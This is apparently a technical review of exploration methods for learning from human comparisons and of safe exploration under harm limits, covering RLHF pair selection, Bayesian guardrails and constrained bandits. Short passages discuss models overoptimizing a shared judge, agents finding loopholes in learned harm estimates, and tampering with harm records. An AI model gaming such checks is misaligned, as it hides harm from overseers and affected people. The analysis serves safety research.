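If all 100 outputs give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, the variance is zero and the system doesn't ask the rater. The rater's choice is random in that case, so seeing it would teach the system nothing. If half of the outputs give the first answer a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a single choice is good evidence about which half is right.

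One of the prompts asked whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery was negative or positive. Among 16 answers, these pairs had the lowest and highest variance:

| Pair | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | "Positive sentiment." | "Positive." |
| Most informative | "Neutral." | "positive" |

A choice between the first two answers shows at most which wording raters prefer, while a choice between the other two shows how they understand the comment, or whether they accept an answer that wasn't among the options in the question.

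Asghari and colleagues picked these examples using the networks' initial weights, before any comparisons. The variation therefore reflects how differently the reward model represents the answers, not anything it has learned about raters. This is a reasonable way to choose the first pairs, but the examples don't show whether the outputs still differ on the right pairs after training.

### What the tenfold gain includes

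The experiment compared four methods, with up to 200,000 training prompts and one comparison for each:

| Method | Source of the answers | When the models learn | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | After all the comparisons | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | From scratch, every 25,600 comparisons | Two random answers |
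| Online | The current model | Every 64 comparisons | Two of 16 answers, at random |
| Information-directed | The current model | Every 64 comparisons | The two of 16 with the highest variance |

The measure of success was the win rate, the average probability that the rater prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, on 1,000 separate prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five.

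This gain comes from two changes. Online training lets the rater compare answers from an improving model, and the variance rule selects among those answers. The last two methods are nearly the same apart from the variance rule, so the difference between their results is the rule's effect. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, interprets the win-rate curves as showing that online and periodic training both helped but did not close the gap. The whole tenfold saving therefore should not be credited to uncertainty estimates. Periodic training could not have helped within the first 20,000 comparisons, because its first retraining came later.

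In earlier versions of online training, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. The usual update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with signals of equal size. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. Both online methods in the comparison used it. The team also tried updating the language model without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

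### A projection to a billion comparisons

The thousandfold figure comes from fitting a curve to the measured win rates. The formula for the win rate after $n$ comparisons is

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. According to the fitted curves, a million comparisons with the information-directed method would be worth a billion with offline training. That is 5,000 times as many as the offline method received in the experiment.

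Small changes in the fit make a large difference when extrapolating this far. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of $n$. That power must be about 1.2 for the saving to rise from a factor of 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million. With a power of 0.8, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230, and with 1.5 it would be about 3,500.

The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving until they win every comparison. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that every method's curve appeared to level off. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward model, most of which stayed fixed during training. The 2026 system trains much more of the model and may level off later. But if the information-directed curve flattens while the offline curve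 is still rising, the saving will shrink.

### Simulated raters who also judged the results

A reward model made all the choices in the experiment, and no people took part. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. The same reward model also judged which model won.

This is a fair way to measure how quickly a system learns a complicated set of preferences, because the simulator was far more complex than the model learning from it and the test prompts were new. However, the simulator was easier to learn from than real raters in one respect. It turned its scores into choices by the same formula that the reward model assumed, so the model's assumptions about rater mistakes were exactly right. Real raters get tired, misread answers and disagree with each other, so their choices may not follow that formula.

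Using one simulator as both rater and judge also conceals overoptimization, because the judge shares the rater's mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that used the same automated judges to train small language models and to measure their win rates. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10%. Stronger judges caused less damage, and the Gemini simulator is presumably among the stronger ones. A separate test of the models' abilities, or a small sample of human ratings, would have helped to show whether overoptimization occurred.

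*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two practical problems with real raters. Some automatically chosen questions are unnatural, such as a choice between a very bad option and an irrelevant one, and people can't be kept waiting while a system works out what to ask. The waiting may be manageable here. If raters took ten minutes over each batch of 64, 20,000 comparisons would take about 52 hours of rating, plus the time to compute the updates.

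More fundamentally, as in online DPO, the system can only show raters answers the language model already tends to give. An answer the model gives once in 100,000 attempts appears among the 16 for only about one prompt in 6,250. The experiment also restricted the model to the five most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, which ruled out any answer that needs a less likely one. Training gradually makes new answers likely enough to appear. Exploratory bonuses could speed this up, and developers could combine them with a rule for choosing pairs.

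### Why the most uncertain pair may be the wrong one

The information-directed method maximises a variance, without calculating regret or information. Despite its name, it is therefore different from information-directed sampling, which minimises squared expected regret per unit of information about the best option.

Variance is only a rough guide to how much information a rater's choice will give. Suppose that for one pair of answers, half of the outputs predict a 40% chance that a rater will choose the first answer, and half predict 60%. For another pair, the predictions are 0% and 20%. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs, but a rater's choice on the first pair gives about 0.03 bits of information about which half is right, compared with about 0.11 bits on the second.

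Ignoring regret matters mainly if a company shows the pairs to its users instead of paid raters. Information-directed sampling would then select a slightly less informative pair in which both answers were likely to be useful.

The rule can also pick pairs that don't help the system choose an answer. Suppose the reward model is sure that two of the 16 answers are far better than the rest, but very unsure which of two poor answers is worse. The rule picks the two poor answers for raters to compare. The result may help with other prompts, but it won't change the system's answer to this one.

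Dwaracherla and colleagues had tested nearly the same rule in 2024, under the name "infomax". Their system wrote 100 answers to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small language model, and used ten networks to estimate uncertainty. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. This form of posterior sampling draws two of the networks at random and compares the best answer according to each. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance of random pairs after 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected that infomax collected information whether or not it helped to find good answers.

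The 2026 experiment used the variance rule again, and its four methods did not include double Thompson sampling. The rule may be less wasteful there because the language model keeps improving and writes fewer poor answers. The language model in the 2024 system did not change. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) had already combined Thompson sampling with a language model that learns online, and reported positive results.

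An older method chooses questions only for information that could affect what the system does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that collects food for somebody whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods in the room, but the robot can take only a few steps, and only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. A method designed to learn every taste equally well would ask about all four.

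The method draws reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. In one simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method's regret was 2.2, compared with 15 to 17.5 for three simpler ways of choosing questions. But the calculations took about 40 hours instead of two or three. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model learned this way may not carry over to other environments.

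Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object for a different reason to asking about whatever is most uncertain. They want to predict the winner of every pair correctly. Suppose half of the outputs give the first answer a 60% chance of winning and half give it 98%. The variance is large, but the first answer is the likely winner either way. Outputs split between 45% and 55% vary much less, but they leave the likely winner in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore ask about near-ties, and their method needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

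Near-ties seem less important than this suggests for a system that has to choose answers. A 55% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, so picking the wrong answer loses little reward. A 60% chance corresponds to a difference of 0.4 and a 98% chance to 3.9, and training under a KL penalty uses the size of the difference as well as its sign.

### A guarantee for information-directed sampling with comparisons

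Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, developed a theory for tasks with several steps. In each episode, their system chooses the policy

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{\mathbb{E}_t[V_\pi] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I_t^\pi\Big\}.$$

The first term is the policy's expected value, and $I_t^\pi$ is the information that following the policy should provide about the environment. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much information counts relative to value. This weighted sum replaces the ratio of squared regret to information, although the proof still uses the ratio. To avoid collecting useless detail, the system treats environments as the same if they differ very little in value. A rater then compares the policy's outcome with that of a fixed baseline policy.

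With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Qi and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret over $T$ episodes is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithms. This is only $\sqrt{H}$ times the rate that Goo and Hong proved for posterior sampling with visible rewards. Learning only from comparisons adds surprisingly little to Qi and colleagues' bound, but it adds a large factor to Feng and Fu's bound for posterior sampling.

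Qi and colleagues avoid the factor by assuming that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment. Their bound also includes a constant, $T_0$, which doesn't grow with $T$ but whose size they don't specify. This constant presumably reflects the difficulty of learning from comparisons. If so, the theorem describes long-run performance but not how many comparisons a system needs before it behaves well.

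The information term also overstates what the system learns from raters, because it counts what the system would learn from seeing numerical rewards, which raters never provide. A faster, approximate version leaves the rater's choice out of the information calculation and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward at each step. This version has a regret bound of the same order and works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, but it may lead the system to explore uncertainty that a rater's comparison can't resolve.

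### When random pairs do as well

Other researchers have found less benefit from choosing pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an epistemic neural network to choose which answers from 30 language models to compare, with another language model as the rater. They then used the chosen comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

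| Rule for choosing pairs | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling were worse than random choice for training the language model. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong answers, and Melikidze and colleagues explain that DPO learns little from such pairs because the winner is hardly better than the loser. DeltaUCB applies optimism to the difference between two answers by choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap. For the reward model, infomax was better than random choice by just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant.

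These results are compatible with the DeepMind experiment, which uses the uncertain pairs it queries to improve the reward model, then trains the language model on both those pairs and the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The difference in scores between those answers provides a clear direction for training. A developer who adopted the variance rule but trained the language model directly on the raters' choices could easily do worse than with random pairs.

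A study by Oh and colleagues also found no significant advantage for active selection, which made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Their rule selected the prompts with the most varied model answers, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It didn't measure uncertainty about the reward, so the result is weak evidence about the DeepMind method. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did help with the one Gemma model in the study, by avoiding the severe loss of general ability that random pairs sometimes caused.

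### What faster learning leaves open

Asghari and colleagues argue that efficient exploration is a cornerstone of safety because safety depends on gathering the right data, including data about how people want a system to use its abilities. Comparisons are expensive when only specialists can judge the answers, as in medicine. If a system needs a tenth as many comparisons, developers can afford better raters or cover more subjects.

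Faster learning also shortens the time during which a system acts on wrong ideas. Suppose a service collects 1,000 comparisons and gives 100,000 answers a day. Reducing the comparisons it needs from 200,000 to 20,000 cuts the learning period from 200 days to 20, and the answers given in that period from 20 million to two million. Those two million answers still need to be reasonable, and a rule for choosing which pairs to show raters doesn't determine what they should be.

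The DeepMind system used the 100 outputs to measure its uncertainty when choosing questions, but trained the language model on a single estimate of the reward. Developers could also use these outputs to penalise answers on which the outputs disagree, as pessimistic ensembles do when selecting answers. This would miss some errors, because the 100 outputs share most of the reward model and therefore many of its mistakes.

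A system that learns faster from raters also picks up their mistakes sooner. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI systems advance, and suggest that AI could help raters judge. The safety argument for a superintelligent system depends heavily on whether such help works.

Comparisons collected from a group of raters may also reveal little about what a particular person wants. The email assistant could learn from 20,000 comparisons that most people like it to send replies itself, and still be unsure whether its own user does. Until it finds out, it needs some rule for deciding whether to send them.

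## Keeping harm below a limit while learning

Even if the email assistant doesn't yet know whether its user wants it to send replies, it can estimate how much damage sending them might do. In the original example, the 16% chance of real damage counted only as low reward, which the chance of a high reward could outweigh. A designer can instead measure harm separately and limit it, for example to a 5% chance of damage in any week. The assistant then seeks reward only through actions that stay within the limit.

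A separate limit is useful when nobody can say how much reward would make up for the harm, or when one person gets the reward and another suffers the harm. But the assistant knows the harm of a new action no better than it knows the reward, so it needs a rule for handling uncertain harm, which may differ from its rule for uncertain reward.

### A slot machine that can explode

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a test in which seeking reward leads directly to harm. An agent plays a bandit with ten arms for up to 25 rounds. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. Each feature has a hidden weight of 0 or 1, and an arm's average reward is the sum of its features' weights. Individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

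The threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, about 4.1. An arm with an average reward of 2 therefore explodes in about 2% of rounds, one with an average of 3 in 13%, and one with an average of 4 in 45%. Bengio and colleagues wanted to imitate cases in which what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible sets of weights. Because the arms share features, a reward from one arm is also evidence about the others. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward but chooses partly at random. Before each choice, a guardrail removes the arms it estimates to be too dangerous. If it removes all ten, the episode ends.

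### Blocking an action on one plausible warning

Call each possible set of weights a theory, and let $p_i$ be the current probability of theory $i$, with the theories sorted from most to least probable. The main guardrail keeps theory $i$ if

$$p_i \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. It then works out the chance of harm from an action under every theory it has kept, and blocks the action if the highest of these exceeds a limit $C$.

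For example, the email assistant might have three theories about how people react to automatic replies. It gives the first a probability of 70%, the second 25% and the third 5%. A week of sending replies has a 1% chance of serious harm under the first theory, 2% under the second and 60% under the third. The limit is 3%.

| Guardrail | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 4.2% | Block |
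| Most cautious plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2% | Allow |
| Most cautious plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 60% | Block |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail drops the third theory and becomes less cautious than a plain average. Looking for the worst case protects against harm only if the cut-off is low enough.

Let $w$ be the probability of the true theory before any evidence. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $w$ is above zero and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail's estimate is at least the true chance of harm for every action in every round. If the third theory is true and started with a probability of 10%, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.005.

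The proof tracks $1/p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the true theory. As long as the true theory generates the evidence, $1/p$ does not increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $1/p$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is then at most $\delta$. So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, $p$ always stays above $\delta w$, where $w$ is its starting value, and the guardrail never drops the true theory. The observations don't have to be independent, which is important because the agent's choices depend on what it has already seen.

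In the exploding bandit, $w$ is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. A realistic model of the world would have far more theories, and the true one could start with a tiny probability. The cut-off would then have to be so low that the guardrail also kept many far-fetched theories, some of which would predict harm from almost anything.

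### Deaths and reward as the cut-off changes

Bengio and colleagues compared this guardrail with three others over 10,000 episodes. The first averages over the posterior, the second has access to the true weights, and the third uses the single theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. The third's guarantee assumes independent observations, which this bandit's are not, and it applies only after an unspecified number of observations.

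| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | Almost none for small $C$, many for $C$ = 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None for small $C$, frequent for larger $C$ | Moderate |
| Plausible theories, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut too many episodes short |
| Plausible theories, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
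| Plausible theories, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

When $\alpha$ is near 0, where the theorem applies, the guardrail blocks almost every arm, so the agent is safe mainly because it hardly plays. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail sometimes did better than the average and sometimes worse, so these results give a designer little reason to prefer it there. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

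They also let an agent choose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true 50% chance of harm, the estimate was usually too low. Less dangerous actions raised the overall figure, so a designer who checked only that figure would miss the failures that matter most.

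### Why a 10% limit allows a 93% chance of disaster

Even the guardrail with the true weights allowed many explosions at $C$ = 10%, because the limit applies to each round separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk in every round has a $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%, chance of causing an explosion within 25 rounds. With a 1% risk per round, the chance is still 22%, and keeping it to 5% requires a limit of about 0.2% per round. Similarly, if the email assistant used all of its 5% weekly limit every week, it would have a 93% chance of doing damage within a year.

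A designer who cares about total harm can set a limit for the whole episode. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent keeps a running total of the harm so far and makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it switched to a policy already known to be safe. It uses both numbers to choose its actions, so it can switch to the safe policy before exceeding the limit. The guarantee of staying within the limit covers every episode. The agent can also practise riskier behaviour in a learned simulation.

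### Learning about risky actions from safe ones

Once a guardrail blocks an action, any evidence that the action is safe has to come from permitted actions. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) points out that when actions have nothing in common, taking a safe one gives no information about the harm from any other. In that case, a system that must almost certainly respect the limit in every round can never try anything new.

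Researchers therefore often assume that harm is a linear function of the action. An action is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, with average reward $\theta^\top x$ and average harm $\mu^\top x$. The average harm must not exceed a limit $\tau$ in any round. The system knows neither $\theta$ nor $\mu$. In most versions, it sees noisy measurements of both reward and harm after each action. In an early version, *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), it never observes the harm.

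For instance, suppose the email assistant chooses what share $x$ of the messages to answer by itself. The harm is $ax$ and the limit is 0.25. Answering one message in ten gives evidence about $a$, and so about how much harm answering half of them would do. Say the evidence puts $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value is 0.5. If more automatic replies are always better apart from the harm, the best permitted share is 50%.

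| Rule for uncertain harm | Value of $a$ used | Share answered | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 0.6 | 42% | 0.21 |
| Optimism | 0.4 | 63% | 0.31 |
| Posterior sampling | A random draw | Mostly between 42% and 63% | Mostly between 0.21 and 0.31 |

Recent papers measure regret and violations of the limit separately. They count only harm above the limit and shortfalls in reward, so a harmless week can't make up for one that exceeded the limit.

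### Optimism about reward with pessimism about harm

The system can also be pessimistic about harm and optimistic about reward. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), it calculates the highest plausible harm of each option and discards those that exceed the limit. It then picks the remaining option with the highest plausible reward. It has to start with an action already known to be safe so that it respects the limit in the first round, before it has any data.

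The usual proof for optimism doesn't work here, because pessimism about harm may have ruled out the best action. But the system can still move from the safe action towards the best one until the highest plausible harm reaches the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues enlarge the reward bonus until this compromise looks at least as good as the best action really is.

Let $r_0$ and $c_0$ be the reward and harm of the safe action, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the 2024 paper, it is enough to multiply the ordinary bonus by

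$$1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau - c_0}.$$

If the limit is $\tau = 0.25$ and the safe action has reward $r_0 = 0.5$ and harm $c_0 = 0.05$, the factor is 6. If the safe action's harm is 0.24 instead, the factor rises to 101. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}\,(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$. When the safe action's harm is just below the limit, there is little room to experiment, and learning can be very slow.

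The 2020 version limits the average harm of a random choice between arms, so the system can explore by mostly taking the safe arm and occasionally another. This works even when the arms have nothing in common. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) describes such mixtures as a standard technique.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows what can happen in a clinical trial when the limit applies to the expected harm of a random choice between treatments. One treatment has a reward of 0.5 and no harm, and the other has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1. With a limit of 0.1, the best permitted mixture gives the harmful treatment to an average of one patient in ten for as long as the trial lasts. The expected harm stays within the limit for every patient,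 but those who get the harmful treatment still receive a harm of 1.

### Optimism about harm as well

In a second paper from 2022, *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, the same three researchers let the system try any action that is safe under at least one plausible value of $\mu$. Among these, it chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. It does not need a known safe action. If it overestimates an action's safety, the resulting measurements quickly reveal the mistake.

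Under mild conditions, regret then grows only with $(\log T)^2$, while the total violation grows as $d\sqrt{T}$. Most violations become very small. If the designer ignores any excess below some fixed margin, the remaining total also grows only with $(\log T)^2$.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama prove that for any method there is a problem in which regret or violations grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. In the email example, $a$ could be slightly above or slightly below 0.5, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and noisy measurements over $T$ rounds can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Any share the assistant chooses is too low for one case or too high for the other, and the small errors add up to about $\sqrt{T}$.

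The researchers compared their doubly optimistic method with a pessimistic one in a simulation with two-dimensional actions and 10,000 rounds. The pessimistic method never exceeded the limit, but its regret was over 7,000, more than a third of the reward it could have earned. The doubly optimistic method had almost no regret and a total violation of about 800, an average of 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. On these figures, it is the better choice if one unit of excess harm matters less than about nine units of reward. A designer who tolerates violations therefore has to weigh harm against reward, which the separate limit was meant to avoid.

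Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama defend the tolerance by pointing out that many limits are not sharp. If a drug lowers a patient's liver score slightly more than the guidelines allow, the effect on health is practically the same as at the limit. They add that the limits apply to averages, so even a permitted dose will harm some patients. This defense is reasonable for harm that increases gradually, but poor for harm such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

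The number of mistakes the system needs also matters. In their version with separate arms, the system tries every arm once, however dangerous, and then drops an arm once the evidence shows it is unsafe. Suppose the limit is a 20% rate of side effects, and an unsafe treatment works better than any safe one. Over 10,000 patients, the main term of their bound allows about 330 uses of that treatment if its side-effect rate is 30%, and about 40 if it is 50%.

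### Posterior sampling under a limit

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) applies posterior sampling to the reward but keeps a pessimistic limit on harm. The simulation above used this as its pessimistic method. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, sample the harm too. Their system adds random noise to its estimates of reward and harm, with more noise where data are scarce, and finds the action that would be best if the noisy estimates were true.

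The best permitted action often causes exactly as much harm as the limit allows. A randomly sampled estimate of its harm is then above the limit about half the time, however much data the system has. If the action is at nine separate limits and the estimates are sampled independently, all nine fall within their limits only about once in 512 rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore use the same random vector for every estimate, with the sign reversed for harm. A draw that makes an action look more rewarding also makes it look less harmful, so the system often chooses optimistically.

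Such an action may be unsafe. If the designer provides a known safe action, the system moves its choice towards that action until the highest plausible harm is within the limit. Without one, the system can make several draws per round and use the one with the highest predicted reward. A third version makes one draw but adds forced experiments. It assumes some action stays strictly within the limit, but the designer doesn't need to know which one.

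The table shows how regret and total violations grow, ignoring constants and logarithms except where they are the main term. The reward of the best permitted action is $r^*$, and $\Xi$ measures how clearly the best action stands out from the alternatives.

| Method | Regret | Total violation | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm | $\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\,d\sqrt{T}$ | 0 | A safe action |
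| Optimism about both | $d^2\log^2 T/\Xi$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ | Some permitted action exists |
| Sampling, then moving towards safety | $\big(1+\frac{r^*-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)\sqrt{d^3T}$ | 0 | A safe action |
| Sampling with forced experiments | As above, for the most favourable safe action | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | Some action is strictly within the limit |
| Sampling with several draws | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | Some permitted action exists |

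The zeros hold only with high probability. The bounds for sampling are larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, but sampling is much faster. With nine dimensions and nine limits, the practical version of double optimism would solve about 3.6 trillion optimisation problems per round, while sampling would solve one, or a number that grows with the logarithm of the round number.

Gangrade and Saligrama ran the version with a known safe action on a problem of that size, 100 times for 50,000 rounds each. Neither this version nor the 2019 method had any violations, but this version had slightly lower regret and ran about five times as fast. In the version without a safe action, extra draws reduced regret significantly and increased violations slightly, as one would expect because extra draws add optimism.

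*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 30 sampled models in simulated tasks with many steps. Two of its three ways of drawing the models led to no observed violations. The third led to small violations in only one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. These results are encouraging, but finding no violations in simulation is weak evidence about harms that occur once in a million rounds.

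### What the harm measure leaves out

Being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm seems sensible, because overestimating a reward gives somebody a disappointing round that the system learns from, while underestimating a harm gets somebody hurt. But the system treats anything the designer doesn't count as harm as part of the reward, so it is optimistic about that too.

Suppose the designer of the Lavaland robot had set a strict limit on collisions but hadn't thought of lava. Crossing lava involves no collision, so the lava route would pass the safety test, and the robot would seek out lava because it might be valuable. A robot that was pessimistic about everything would take the detour. So when the measure of harm is incomplete, the mixed rule can be more dangerous than pessimism about everything.

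The action a system treats as safe may also be unsafe. Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to assume that one action is safe by a wide margin in every situation. For example, drafting replies for approval is harmless for most people, but perhaps not for someone who approves every draft without reading it.

Designers could try to learn the measure of harm from people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the harm function and the acceptable limit as unknown. The limit is especially hard to learn from comparisons of two options, which don't show whether either is safe enough.

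A guardrail that relies on a learned estimate of harm also has the same weakness as best-of-N selection. An agent that proposes many actions will eventually find some that pass only because the estimate is wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find such loopholes.

They also discuss faulty records of harm. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and under another, only that harm has been recorded. While the record is accurate, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative probability. Once some harm goes unrecorded, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose both started at 50%, and the first gave a 99% chance that this harm would appear in the record, while the second predicted that it wouldn't. When the harm doesn't appear, the first theory's probability falls to about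 1%. After a few more failures, the guardrail may drop the first theory and would then allow an agent to do damage as long as it went unrecorded.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the observations come from the true theory. However, if $\alpha$ is low enough, the guardrail still uses both theories before the first failure. If the first theory treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt. This doesn't help when the record fails without any tampering, for example because the user never finds out that a reply offended someone.

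## Exploration where some mistakes are permanent

A limit on harm helps only if the system can estimate an action's harm before taking it. It may have no evidence about a new action, and some mistakes are permanent. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes a simple case. An agent's first choice between two actions sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The agent doesn't know which action leads where, and no single way of choosing does well in both possible worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it.

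### Adding a safe option

Suppose the agent also has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 at every step and leaves the other two actions available. The agent learns nothing about those two by repeating the safe one, and each is equally likely to be the one that leads to heaven. We can compare the three actions by their average reward per step over a long future.

In each possible world, one of the two unknown actions is best. An optimistic agent values both actions at 1 and takes one immediately. Posterior sampling draws one of the two worlds and takes the action that leads to heaven there. Information-directed sampling also takes an unknown action at once, because doing so reveals which world the agent is in and has an expected regret of 0.5, only slightly higher than the safe action's 0.4. Under all three rules, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up in hell permanently. A pessimistic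 agent always takes the safe action, because that action's reward is 0.6 and an unknown action's worst case is 0. An agent that maximises expected reward also takes the safe action, since an unknown action's expected reward is only 0.5.

If hell lasted for only one step, trying an unknown action would be worth nearly 1, because a bad result would show the agent where heaven was. Even a pessimistic agent that planned ahead would try one, since the worst outcome would be a single bad step. When hell is permanent, the agent learns which action was right only after it can no longer take it. Optimism, posterior sampling and information-directed sampling do not account for this difference, so an agent using any of them makes the same first choice in both versions.

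They also gamble at much worse odds. Suppose the choice is between the same safe action and just one unknown action, which has a 5% chance of leading to heaven and a 95% chance of leading to hell.

| Rule | Chance of trying it at each choice | Chance of being in hell after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 100% | 95% |
| Posterior sampling | 5% | 94% |
| Information-directed sampling | 3.6% | 93% |
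| Pessimism | 0% | 0% |
| Highest average | 0% | 0% |

As with the email assistant, choosing at random only delays the gamble, because the safe action teaches the agent nothing.

Small risks accumulate too, as they did with the exploding bandit. If each new action carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 of them is about 37%. An agent can survive an endless series of new actions only if the risks shrink fast enough. If the $n$th new action carries a risk of $1\%/n^2$, for example, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%.

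### What it means to become optimal

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposed two definitions of learning to act optimally in an unknown environment. It considered every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, and later work added environments with randomness. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$. The value $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the expected discounted future reward of following policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point.

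An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time. An agent that makes a mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal.

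Both definitions measure the gap from wherever the agent has ended up. In hell every policy is equally bad, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted this and thought it unavoidable. Hutter had already suggested in 2000 counting the fatal choice as one wrong decision rather than as the loss of all later reward, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a fair way to assign blame, but the later reward is still lost.

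### Why the agent must keep trying everything

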